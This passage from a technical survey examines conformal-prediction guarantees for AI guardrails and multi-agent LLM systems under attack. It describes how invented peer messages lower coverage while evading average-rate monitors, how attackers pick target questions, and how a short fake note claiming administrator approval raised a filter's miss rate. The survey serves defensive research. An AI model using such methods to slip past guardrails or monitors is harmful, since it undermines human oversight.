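A developer who monitors coverage usually watches the overall rate. To see what that rate hides, Hu and Su averaged the four models' answer probabilities into one pooled predictor and calibrated it. They then looked at which questions an attacker would want to target. Questions with very low confidence in the correct answer are poor targets because the sets mostly miss that answer anyway. The best targets are in the tenth of questions just above the threshold, where the sets only narrowly include the correct answer.

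In this band, coverage fell from 87.3% without the peers to 47.4% with them, while overall coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7%. The band contains only about 30 questions, so its figures are rough, but coverage in it also fell for each of the four models. The table shows the four models with separate thresholds.

| Model | Average fall in the probability of the correct answer | Overall coverage beside wrong peers | Coverage in the band beside wrong peers (about 87% alone) |
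|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 60% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 73% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.23 | 81% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.15 | 90% | 71% |

Gemma was the model that held up, with overall coverage exactly on target, but coverage in its band still fell 16 points. By the crossing identity, as many questions must have gained coverage elsewhere as lost it, so a monitor that tracked only the average would have reported no problem.

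High confidence did not protect models from the influence of their peers. Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B were about equally confident when alone, yet the peers lowered Qwen's probability for the correct answer five times as much as Gemma's. The larger Qwen2.5-32B was the most confident model tested, and coverage in its band fell from 87% to 30%. How often a model switched its answer to match the peers was a better predictor, and a developer can measure this before deployment. Each comparison included only six models, so Hu and Su recommend this test for ranking candidates and do not propose a safe cutoff.

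Finding the band requires the correct answers, which a real attacker may not have. In a separate test, Hu and Su therefore simulated attackers who lacked the answers and each attacked only 10% of the questions. One sent ordinary queries first and picked the questions on which the system reported the least confidence. Coverage on these fell from 92.2% to 51.9%. Another saw only the prediction sets and picked the questions with the largest ones, and coverage on those questions fell by 37.9 points. A third never queried the system and ranked the questions with a different model, and coverage fell by 36.4 points. When the 10% was picked at random, coverage fell by 14.3 points.

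In the first of these attacks, overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%, because the 40-point loss affected just a tenth of the questions. That drop is well within the 10-point limit that the total variation bound sets for an attacker who controls 10% of cases. It is also hard to distinguish from chance on a test of this size, because even without an attack, overall coverage varied between random splits with a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

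The errors matter more when software acts on the sets. Hu and Su reproduced a published safety rule for groups of models, under which the system acts automatically if the prediction set contains a single answer and otherwise refers the question to a person. When the peers had changed the top answer from right to wrong, the pooled system acted on the attacker's answer without asking anyone on 12.1% of questions. For Qwen2.5-32B the figure was 71.4%. Li's empty sets would have alerted an operator, but a set with one wrong answer looks the same as a set with one right answer.

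### What it costs to get the coverage back

A stricter target helps. At α = 0.05, coverage beside the wrong peers was 86.4%, 8.6 points short of the target instead of 16.1. The shortfall in the pooled predictor's band halved from 42.6 points to 21.3, and the share of flipped questions on which the system acted on the attacker's answer fell from 12.1% to 1.9%. However, the average set under attack grew from 2.4 to 3.3 of the four options, and the system acted at all on only 2.6% of attacked questions, down from 9.2%. At α = 0.01 the coverage loss disappeared, but the sets contained nearly all the options.

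Vacuous sets also explain why adaptive prediction sets (APS), a common alternative, appeared robust. APS adds options in order of probability until the total reaches a calibrated level. Here that level was 0.9997, and the sets contained 4.0 of the four options on average. An attacker can't remove the correct answer from such a set, and coverage in the band changed by between −3 and +6 points. But the safety rule acted on only 4.5% of questions even without an attack.

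Reweighting the calibration data doesn't restore the lost coverage, because the questions are the same before and after the attack, so every weight equals one. Calibrating on answers given beside the wrong peers made the calibration and test cases exchangeable again, and coverage returned to 90.0% overall and 83.9% in the band. To reach this coverage, the pooled predictor had to keep every option with a probability above 0.9%, compared with the original threshold of 10.3%. The safety rule then acted on 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6% for the original system without an attack.

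That comparison somewhat overstates how much the repair reduces automatic action, since the attack had already cut it to 9.2% under the original threshold. But the looser threshold applies to every question, so it also enlarges the sets for questions that nobody has attacked.

Hu and Su argue that a defender usually can't make this repair, because it requires knowing which questions the attacker will target, and a defender who knew that could set those questions aside. This seems slightly too strong, because a defender could invent wrong peers for every calibration question and accept larger sets everywhere, an idea Hu and Su list as worth testing. The resulting guarantee would cover attackers who write the same sort of messages, but a different style of message could break it again.

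### The least a system must withhold

Part of the lost autonomy is unavoidable, whatever method the defender uses. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies systems that may decline to answer and must keep the average loss on the answers they do give at or below α. Let μ be the average loss if the system answered everything, M the largest possible loss on one answer, and p the share of inputs it answers. The answered inputs contribute at most αp to μ, and the withheld inputs contribute at most M(1−p). Therefore μ ≤ αp + M(1−p), and rearranging gives

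share withheld ≥ (μ − α)/(M − α)

Suppose half of the answers are wrong, each error counts as a loss of 1 and the limit is 10%. Then μ = 0.5, M = 1 and α = 0.1, and the system must withhold at least 0.4/0.9, or 44%, of its answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would have to withhold about 445, which leaves 55 errors among 555 answers if all the withheld answers are wrong. If the score doesn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones, the system must withhold more.

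The floor on the share of outputs withheld can be high even without an attack. Kotte calculates that at a 10% error limit, a 72-billion-parameter model that extracts names from news text must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs, and a 3-billion-parameter model at least 35.6%. On a set of open-ended factual questions where the models' average error rate was 80%, the floor was 78%. An attack that raises the error rate μ also raises the floor, and recalibration cannot lower it.

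Most of the autonomy lost in the peer experiment probably lies above this floor. On a typical split, the peers changed the pooled system's top answer from right to wrong on 64 of about 150 test questions, so at least 43% of its top answers were wrong. Keeping errors to 10% of the answers given would have meant withholding at least 36% of the answers. After recalibration, the safety rule referred 96% of the questions to a person. The comparison is loose because the two rules control different quantities, but the difference suggests that the attack caused most of the loss by making right and wrong answers hard to tell apart.

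### Who enforces the assumption

The attack does not contradict the theorem behind conformal prediction, because it broke the theorem's assumption of exchangeability. Coverage came back once the calibration data matched the test data. Hu and Su agree that the method works as advertised under its assumption, but they argue that nothing enforces that assumption in a system whose agents read one another's messages, and that an attacker who controls the messages necessarily acts after calibration.

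The objection is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help a company that relies on the certificate. An auditor can make test cases exchangeable by drawing them at random from a fixed pool, but the operator of a public service can't, because users choose the inputs. Sometimes the operator can enforce the assumption by other means. Hiding the peers' messages would return each model to the conditions of its calibration, but it would also remove any useful information from honest peers. How urgent this is depends on how easily an attacker can write to the channel. In the experiment the attacker controlled all six messages, and Hu and Su have not yet carried out the attack inside a deployed system.

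Several certification papers from 2026 state the assumption openly, though not always where a buyer would look. In the abstract of *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) offers "exact, finite-sample, distribution-free guarantees" as a basis for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. In a remark in the calibration section, Mouzouni adds that exchangeability "fails by design" if someone chooses the test queries adversarially after seeing the calibration set, and that this is "outside our threat model". Mouzouni also describes the procedure as valid for any agent, including one with adversarial biases. Both statements are correct, because the guarantee holds for a bad model, whose errors already show up in the calibration scores, but not when a user picks questions to defeat the model.

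In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) certifies a filter on an agent's actions but excludes such attacks by assuming a "benign calibration regime", where the harmful actions in the calibration set are exchangeable with those the agent will propose later. For an attacker who can make limited changes to what the filter reads, Ray adds a term to the risk bound. This term can be large, since a 16-token note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold for eight of eleven language models acting as the filter. Ray concludes that naive calibration "is not a security boundary".

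Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) word their claims most carefully. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, they set separate risk limits for different parts of an agent's tool calls, such as a payment's recipient or an email's text. They use the word "certificate" only when the data are exchangeable or after recalibration. When they keep the old thresholds and change the attack, they report how often the system stayed within its limits and claim no guarantee. Their strongest attacker tries several prompts from attack families absent from the calibration data and keeps the successful one that is hardest to detect. They exclude attackers who optimize a prompt using the model's gradients, so even their measured results do not cover an attacker with a copy of the model and time to search.

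## Reweighting the calibration data

When an attacker changes only the mix of inputs, a defender who knows the new mix can restore coverage without labelling any new attacks. The calibration set already contains the right kinds of attack but in the wrong proportions, so the defender can give more weight to the kinds that have become common when setting the threshold. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) derives the weights that bring coverage back to at least 1−α.

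### Weights for a known change in the mix

Suppose a developer calibrates a guardrail on 1,000 attacks, 90% from family A and 10% from family B. The guardrail misses 5% of A and 55% of B, so it misses 10% of attacks overall. If an attacker then switches to sending 90% B and 10% A, the overall miss rate rises to 50%, although the rate for each family is unchanged.

The correction weights each calibration case by the likelihood ratio w(x), which is the probability of the input x under the attacker's distribution divided by its probability under the calibration distribution. The ratio is 10%/90%, or about 0.11, for family A and 90%/10%, or 9, for family B.

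| | Family A | Family B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Misses at the old threshold | 45 | 55 | 100 (10%) |
| Weight per case | 0.11 | 9 | |
| Weighted cases | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Weighted misses | 5 | 495 | 500 (50%) |

The weighted cases reproduce the 50% miss rate, so the defender can work out the damage from the old results alone. To repair it, the defender sets a new threshold with a weighted quantile. Each calibration score gets a share of the total weight:

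share of case i = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

Here x is the new input. The method assigns x's share, w(x) divided by the same total, to a score of infinity, because x's score is unknown and the threshold must allow for the worst case. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares, added up from the lowest score, reach 1−α. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary threshold, and the share at infinity produces the "+1" in its formula.

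For a new attack from family B, the total weight is 1,009, and α = 0.10 allows 100.9 of it to lie above the threshold. The new case takes up 9, which leaves 91.9 for the calibration cases. Since each B case weighs 9, at most ten of the 100 can stay above the threshold, down from 55. The guardrail therefore has to block inputs that look much less suspicious, and some of these will be harmless.

Only the step of the proof that used exchangeability changes. If we know the 1,001 cases but not their order, they are no longer equally likely to be the new one. Each case's probability is proportional to its weight, so any B case is 81 times as likely to be the new one as any A case. The new score therefore falls at or below the weighted 90% quantile with probability at least 90%. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 1 and 81 would give the same threshold. The proof also works only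 if the relation between input and outcome is the same before and after the switch, because otherwise the outcome probabilities would not cancel.

Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same strategy for label shift, in which the mix of true answers changes but the inputs that go with each answer do not. For example, phishing might make up a larger share of a company's email while the phishing messages themselves stay the same.

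Weighting makes the result noisier, since a few heavy cases now determine the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision, is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example this is 1,000²/8,111, or about 123. The true coverage then varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 unweighted cases. Coverage can also be well above the target. Tibshirani and colleagues note that the weighted version seems to have no equivalent of the 1/(n+1) limit on this excess without conditions on the weights, because one case can carry a large share of the total weight.

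They tested the method on 1,503 wind tunnel measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target covered 90.2% of unshifted test cases. When they resampled the test cases to favour certain conditions, coverage fell to 82.2%, and the correct weights brought it back to 90.8%. With these weights, coverage varied more from split to split than it had without a shift. The ordinary method had almost the same spread on unshifted data when they reduced the number of calibration cases to the effective sample size given by the formula, so the smaller effective sample accounts for the extra variation.

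These results concern marginal coverage. A guarantee for the developer's particular calibration set can require more data, because some such bounds depend on the largest weight. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. Under those bounds, the calibration set is effectively 21 times smaller, although the rule of thumb would still count more than three quarters of the cases. The paper obtains a high-probability guarantee by running the weighted method at a stricter level.

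### Weights the defender has to estimate

In the wind-tunnel test, Tibshirani's group knew the true weights because they had created the shift themselves. They also showed how to estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives a probability p that an input is new, that input's weight is p/(1−p). With two different classifiers, coverage averaged 91.0%. One of them sometimes gave a probability of 1, which would have made the weight infinite, so the group limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

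That test had five input variables. Attacks on a language model consist of text, and estimating a ratio between two distributions over text is much harder. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest using the ratio for a simpler variable instead, which is enough when the shift acts only through that variable. In the example, that variable is the attack family, so the defender needs only two percentages.

Even two percentages can be hard to get, because the defender mostly sees the attacks that the guardrail caught. After the switch to 90% B, the old threshold blocks 95% of the A attacks but only 45% of the B attacks, so B makes up 81% of the blocked attacks. A defender who took 81% as B's share of all attacks would use weights of 0.21 for A and 8.1 for B, instead of 0.11 and 9.

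Barber and Tibshirani give a bound, which they credit to Lei and Candès, on how much such an error can reduce coverage. Once the estimated weights are scaled to average 1 on the calibration distribution, the loss is at most half the average absolute difference between the estimated and true weights. For the error above, the bound is 9 percentage points. The actual loss would be much smaller, because the true share of B is only 1.11 times the estimated share. Ignoring sampling error, a threshold that limits misses to 10% under the estimated mix gives at most about 11% under the true one. A moderate error in the mix is therefore tolerable here.

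A change within a family does more damage. Weighting by family is valid only if the attacker's B attacks follow the same distribution as those in the calibration set. If the attacker instead finds one B attack that gets past the new threshold and keeps sending it, the guardrail misses it every time. The weights do not change, because they depend only on the family.

The defender could avoid this by treating the exact text as the input, since a guardrail that runs at temperature zero gives the same text the same verdict every time. But then almost every new attack is missing from the calibration set, so the defender cannot estimate its ratio. In general, finer categories make the assumption harder to break but the ratio harder to estimate.

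If a family is absent from the calibration distribution, the ratio has a zero denominator. Tibshirani's theorem excludes this case by requiring that every kind of input the attacker might send could also have occurred in calibration. If the defender treats the weight as infinite, all of the weight goes to the score of infinity and the resulting set is vacuous, so a guardrail would block the input. No other method can do better without further assumptions, because the calibration data don't depend on the new family's scores. Whatever finite threshold the defender chooses, those scores could all lie above it.

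A family can also be present in the calibration data but too rare for reweighting to produce a useful set, because the set is vacuous whenever the new case's share of the total weight exceeds α. In the earlier example of 99 calibration attacks, about five used an obscure encoding. If attackers send nothing else, those five cases get a weight of 20 each and the rest get zero. The new case also has a weight of 20, which is 17% of the total of 120, so at α = 0.10 the guardrail has to block everything in that encoding.

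### Attacks that depend on earlier results

So far the attacker has picked a new mix without looking at the calibration data. If the attacker instead reads a published test set and looks for something it lacks, the new input depends on those data and the weights above no longer apply. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this pattern feedback covariate shift and solve it for protein engineering. An engineer measures how well some proteins work, trains a model on the results and uses it to propose a new protein. The proposal depends on the data, but it doesn't change how well any given protein works.

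Their weights also depend on the data. A calibration protein's weight depends on how likely the design algorithm would have been to propose that protein if the training data had contained the actual new protein in its place. The engineer has to repeat this calculation for each calibration protein and each possible value of the new measurement. The design algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, provided that the order of the data doesn't affect it. The engineer knows that algorithm, but the defender of a guardrail would need to know how likely the attacker was to choose each input after reading the test set, and how that likelihood would have changed if the test set had been slightly different.

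An attacker who makes many attempts learns from each one. If the relation between input and outcome stays fixed, Prinster and colleagues call this multistep feedback covariate shift. Their theorem on arbitrary joint distributions requires only that the data have a joint density. Given the bag of cases, the probability that a particular one came last is

(total density of the orderings that put it last) / (total density of all orderings)

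These probabilities are the weights. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds without exchangeability. Exchangeability only makes the weights easy to compute, because every ordering then has the same density and each case gets a weight of 1/(n+1).

Two attempts are enough to show what the formula needs. Suppose a log holds an A attack that the guardrail blocked and a B attack that it missed, and nobody recorded which came last. The attacker picks the first family by tossing a coin, switches family with probability 0.8 after a block, and switches with probability 0.1 after a success. With the miss rates from the example, the two orderings have these probabilities:

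- A blocked, then B missed: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.55
- B missed, then A blocked: 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.1 × 0.95

The B attack therefore came last with probability 8/9, or 89%, compared with 50% under exchangeability. The guardrail's rates, 0.95 and 0.55, appear in both lines and cancel, leaving only 0.8 and 0.1, which describe the attacker's habits. Barber and Tibshirani make the same point in general terms. The method needs only the ratios between the densities of different orderings, and under feedback covariate shift these ratios depend only on the rule that selects the inputs.

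The cancellation fails if the defender patches the guardrail between the two attempts. Suppose the patch cuts the miss rate on B from 55% to 5% and doesn't change the miss rate on A. The last factor in the first line becomes 0.05, the second line stays the same, and the probability that the B attack came last drops to 42%. To compute this probability, the defender has to know the patched guardrail's miss rate on B, which is the kind of thing the certificate was supposed to establish. The general theorem still holds after a patch, but the practical algorithms don't apply because they rely on the cancellation.

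The calculation also takes a lot of computing power. With 99 calibration attacks and one new attempt, there are 100! orderings, a number with 158 digits. Under multistep feedback, many orderings share the same density, which reduces the work, but weighting the twentieth attempt would still take about 6 × 10⁴⁰ terms. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors from the last few steps. With three steps, the twentieth attempt needs about 1.6 million terms, but the result is an approximation, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

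They tested it in simulations that started with 32 proteins for training and 32 for calibration, with a model proposing new ones over ten rounds. Keeping three or four steps maintained the target coverage throughout, while the ordinary and one-step methods fell below it. However, some of the prediction intervals were infinitely wide because the model had moved too far from its calibration data. In an appendix they avoid this by limiting how far the model may move in each round, but a defender can't limit an attacker this way.

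### When the defender's own system causes the shift

The missing information is available when the defender's own system chooses the actions. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer with an old policy known to be safe enough and a new one that performs better but may do more harm. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as a language model's probabilities for its possible answers to a prompt. The developer doesn't know how much harm the new policy would do, but can compute how likely each policy is to take any given action. The ratio of these two probabilities is the weight.

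The method keeps the new policy close to the old one by capping the probability of each action at β times its probability under the old policy, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the old model gives the harmful one 1% of the time and the new model 20%. A cap of β = 2 reduces the 20% to 2%, which becomes about 2.4% after rescaling. The cap applies to any answer that has become more than β times as likely, so nobody has to know in advance which answers are harmful.

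To choose β, the method starts with a very small value, at which the capped policy is almost the same as the old one, and raises it in steps. At each step it estimates the capped policy's loss by reweighting the recorded losses from earlier policies, and adds an allowance for the worst possible loss on the next action. It stops before this estimate exceeds α. The search has to start from small values because picking the largest β whose estimate doesn't exceed α would favour policies whose risk was underestimated by chance.

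The resulting guarantee is slightly weaker than α:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

Here B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures the relative change in the chosen β when one calibration case is replaced. With α = 0.10, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 14.5%. The theorem assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences that had to satisfy a constraint. Without the cap, the share of proposals that broke the constraint rose above 80%. With the cap, the developers could set this share through α, and a moderate limit led to slightly better sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid ones.

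The guarantee assumes that the situations themselves keep coming from the same distribution. It could cover a developer who fine-tunes a chatbot and serves the same mix of prompts, because the developer can compute both models' probabilities for any answer. It would no longer apply if attackers responded by writing different prompts. According to the paper, such a shift may require recalibration, or the developer may have to tolerate some excess risk.

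### Weights fixed in advance

A defender who knows neither the attacker's distribution nor the attacker's rule may still have a rough idea of which calibration cases are most relevant, usually the most recent ones. Barber and colleagues allow any weights between 0 and 1, provided that the defender fixes them before seeing the data. The new case gets a weight of 1, and the threshold is again a weighted quantile. Their bound is the weighted form of the one they proved for ordinary conformal prediction:

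coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢ · TV(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Z is the whole sequence of cases, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. The bound holds without a model of the shift. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the weighting does not reduce coverage. With the likelihood-ratio method, however, wrong weights can reduce coverage even when nothing has shifted.

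A natural choice is to multiply the weight by a constant ρ for each step into the past. If the cases are independent and the attackers changed their method abruptly k labelled cases ago, the coverage lost is at most ρ^k, however different the older attacks were. A smaller ρ reduces the weight on old attacks faster, but the calibration then relies on fewer cases. The table shows the trade-off for a long calibration history.

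| ρ | Share of weight at infinity | Effective sample size | Labelled attacks needed after a change to limit the loss to 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 199 | 299 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 39 | 59 |
| 0.91 | 9% | 21 | 32 |

At α = 0.10, a ρ of 0.90 or less puts more than 10% of the weight at infinity, and the guardrail blocks everything. Setting all the weights to zero reduces the bound on the loss to zero, but the guardrail again blocks everything. A defender who uses these weights therefore needs at least about 30 labelled attacks of the new kind before the bound limits the loss to 5 points. Immediately after attackers change their method, the bound permits a complete loss of coverage, and if they change again before the defender has labelled that many attacks, it stays above 5 points.

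Gradual drift is easier to handle. If the distance between a past case and the new one grows by at most 0.0001 per step, the coverage loss with ρ = 0.99 is at most 2 percentage points. Barber and colleagues tried this value of ρ on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, predicting how much power two states would exchange. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% and the weighted version covered 89.0%, with intervals about 7% wider. When they shuffled the data to make them exchangeable, both methods covered close to 90%.

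The coverage loss in the bound is a number of percentage points that does not shrink with the target miss rate, α. A five-point loss raises the maximum miss rate from 10% to 15% at α = 0.10. At α = 0.001, it raises the maximum from 0.1% to 5.1%, about fifty times the target. A defender who wants a very low missed-attack rate can therefore tolerate only very small shifts. Barber's group also prove a multiplicative bound, but it requires stronger assumptions about how the data are contaminated.

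### When only the context changes

All these weights depend on differences between inputs, so they don't help against the attack in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, where invented peers send messages but the questions stay the same. Every weight there equals one, and Hu and Su add that even knowing the attacker's targets would not help. The weight depends only on the question, so it would be the same with or without hostile messages. In their data, weighted and unweighted calibration gave identical coverage.

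Whether the attack is a covariate shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the question together with the messages, the attack is a covariate shift, because the same question with the same messages gets the same scores as before. The weights are then no longer equal to one, but the calibration set contains only questions without messages. It has no cases like the attacked ones, so the prediction set is vacuous.

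Calibrating with invented peer messages would make the ratio finite for the kinds of messages included. Hu and Su object that the attacker can change the messages after seeing the defender's estimate, so there would still be no fixed distribution to use in the ratio.

An attacker who reacts to the estimate is still following some rule, and Prinster and colleagues proved that valid weights exist for any rule that gives the data a joint density. But the defender can't compute those weights without knowing the rule. In practice, the defender still can't rely on reweighting, because an attacker has every reason to keep the rule secret and to change it once the defender has learned it.

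The defender can instead prepare for the worst mix, which is all B in the two-family example. A threshold calibrated on the 100 B cases alone keeps average misses at or below 10% for every mix of A and B, because the guardrail misses A less often. If the guardrail can recognize the family of an incoming attack, which the weighted method also requires, it can use a separate threshold for each family and block fewer harmless inputs that look like A. Neither option requires knowing the attacker's mix, but both assume that the attacks within each family resemble those in the calibration set.

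## Guarantees against any change within a fixed budget

Robust conformal prediction requires only a limit on how far the attacker can change an input, whereas reweighting requires knowing how the attacker chooses inputs. This limit is called the budget, ε. Coverage stays at or above 1−α for any change within the budget, regardless of how much the attacker knows or has learned from earlier attempts.

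Most of this work concerns image classifiers, because the distance between two images is easy to define. A digital image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the usual distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. In CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, each picture has 3,072 numbers. With a budget of ε = 0.125, an attacker can change every number by about 0.002, roughly half a step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, or a single number by 32 steps.

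### The assumption that remains

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, define the goal precisely. Let x be a clean input with true answer y. Prediction sets have robust coverage if

P(y ∈ C(x̃) for every x̃ within ε of x) ≥ 1 − α

Because "for every" is inside the probability, the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model, the threshold and the calibration data, and tries a thousand changes to the same image. At α = 0.10, all thousand fail on at least 90% of images, whereas an ordinary certificate covers only one attempt.

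The clean inputs must still be exchangeable with the calibration data, even though the defender never sees the clean version of an altered image. Exchangeability fails if the attacker chooses which images to alter. As with the obscure encoding, an attacker who sends only images that the defender already misses can raise the miss rate to 100% without exceeding the budget. The change must also leave the true answer the same.

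### Smoothing the score

A neural network's score can jump after a tiny change to the image. In 2021 Asaf Gendler and colleagues proposed randomized smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), which averages the score over random noise so that it can change only slowly. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, set out the method before correcting it:

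1. Start with a score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the probability the model gives an answer.
2. Make many copies of the image, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and average the copies' scores.
3. Convert the average with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An average of 0.50 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1.
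4. Do this for the clean calibration cases and set the threshold τ in the usual way.
5. For a new image, keep every answer whose converted score is at most τ + ε/σ.

The fifth step works because an attack within the budget can move the converted score by at most ε/σ. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud of width σ, and the attack shifts the cloud's centre by at most ε. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much their average scores can differ, however erratic the model is. In the worst case, the model's score jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack's direction, and the converted score moves by exactly ε/σ. So if the true answer scored at most τ on the clean image, it scores at most τ + ε/σ on the altered one and stays in the set.

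With ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, the threshold rises by 0.5 on the converted scale. Suppose calibration puts the threshold at an average score of 0.80, so the ordinary set contains every answer with an average probability of at least 20%. A score of 0.80 converts to 0.84. Adding 0.5 gives 1.34, which converts back to an average score of 0.91, so the robust set contains every answer with an average probability of at least 9%.

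Doubling the noise would halve the shift, but the model would then have to recognize much noisier pictures. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with their own smoothing method. More noise helps only at large budgets. At a small budget of 0.06, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the average set from 1.8 to 2.4 answers.

### The gap in the proof

The ε/σ limit applies to the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute for a neural network. RSCP used the average over a finite number of noisy copies and ignored the sampling error. Its coverage held in experiments, but Yan and colleagues point out that the proof did not apply to the method as people ran it.

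Bounding the sampling error for each calibration case isn't enough, because the threshold depends on all the cases at once. If 10,000 independent bounds each hold with probability 99.9%, the chance that all hold is about 0.005%.

The corrected version, RSCP+, uses the finite average itself as the score. The calibration cases and the new clean case all go through the same random procedure, so their scores are exchangeable and the threshold needs no correction for sampling error. The error matters only in the comparison between the new image before and after the attack. RSCP+ allows for it twice, each time with a margin

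b = √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

where N is the number of noisy copies and β is the probability that the margin is too small. With τ now on the original scale from 0 to 1, the method keeps every answer whose average score is at most

b + Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + ε/σ)

It also calibrates at 1−α+2β instead of 1−α, to pay for the two possible errors.

Yan and colleagues used β = 0.001 and 256 copies, which makes b about 0.116. Starting from the threshold of 0.80, the first margin raises it to 0.916, the allowance for the attack raises it to 0.970, and the second margin raises it to 1.086. No score can exceed 1, so the set contains every answer. With these settings, the same happens for any starting threshold above about 0.64. In their experiments, RSCP+ with ordinary scores returned every possible answer for every image, on CIFAR-10 and on datasets with 100 and 1,000 classes.

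Using 10,000 copies would reduce b to 0.019 and the final threshold in the example to 0.94, but would take about forty times as much computation. Yan's group instead reshaped the score before smoothing it. They ranked each score against 500 held-out cases and passed the rank through a steep S-shaped curve centred on the target coverage. Most scores then end up near 0 or 1, so raising the threshold adds few answers to the set. The average set on CIFAR-10 shrank from ten answers to 2.3. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it shrank to 59 with the help of a tighter error margin.

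The remedy does not always work this well. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, tried it on networks that had not been trained on noisy images, with a smaller budget and less noise. Their sets on CIFAR-10 averaged 8.4 of the ten possible answers, and ranged from reasonable to vacuous depending on which cases happened to be held out for the ranking.

### Verification, counting and a single noisy copy

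VRCP, a method from Jeary's group, uses neural-network verification instead of noise. Verification computes limits on a network's outputs for all inputs in a region by tracking upper and lower bounds through the layers. One version of VRCP finds the lowest score each answer could have anywhere within ε of the received image and compares it with the ordinary threshold. The clean image lies in that region, so the true answer's lowest score can't be above its clean score. The other version uses verification during calibration, setting the threshold from the highest score each calibration case could reach under attack. New images then need only ordinary scoring.

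On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.03 and a 90% target, a standard attack lowered ordinary coverage only to 87.8%, with sets of 1.7 answers on average. The first version of VRCP achieved 98.6% with 4.5 answers. That is a large increase in set size to recover about two points of coverage, but it also protects against stronger attacks that were not tested. Ordinary coverage fell further when the task was to predict the total reward of simulated agents from their starting positions. When the attack could change each input number by up to 0.04, coverage dropped to 74.5% in one of the three simulated tasks. The second version of VRCP raised it to 96.6%, with intervals about 64% longer.

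Verification requires access to the network's weights and becomes slow as networks grow. It took about half a second per image for the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for a larger one, compared with 0.09 seconds for smoothing. Jeary and colleagues expect exact verification to be infeasible for large networks and approximate verification to give bounds too loose to use, which would rule out verifying current language models.

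Zargarbashi and Bojchevski keep the noise but replace the average with a count. For each noisy copy, their method, BinCP, checks whether an answer's score is on the acceptable side of a cut-off, and it keeps the answer if enough copies pass. In their image experiments, calibration chose the cut-off so that for 90% of cases at least 60% of the copies passed. An attack can reduce a 60% share to no less than

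Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.60) − ε/σ)

which is 40% for ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.25. The method therefore asks for only 40% on new images. This single calculation serves for every image, whereas earlier smoothing methods needed a separate bound for each calibration or test case.

Counting also lets the defender use the Clopper–Pearson bound for the sampling error, which is usually tighter than the margin b in RSCP+. On CIFAR-10, about 150 copies are enough to produce small sets, while the previous best method, CAS, needed around 2,000. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) designed CAS to use the whole distribution of the noisy scores, where RSCP used only their mean, and to handle tampering with the calibration data.

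Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need just one noisy copy. Their method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the new image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction. Every case receives the same kind of noise, so the cases stay exchangeable. If the method calibrates for coverage c, coverage under attack is at least

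Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − ε/σ)

With a shift of 0.5, calibrating for 90% coverage guarantees 78% under attack, and calibrating for 96.3% guarantees 90%. At a budget of 0.12, the formula requires calibrating for 96.1%, and measured coverage on unaltered images was also 96.1%.

A larger budget requires more calibration cases. At ε = 0.37 and σ = 0.25, the method has to calibrate for 99.7% coverage, which takes about 350 cases. The experiment had about 200, so the prediction sets were vacuous.

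The table compares the smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and a 90% target. It gives the average number of answers per set, out of ten. The budget for the two RSCP+ rows was 0.125, and their results used far more calibration data than the others.

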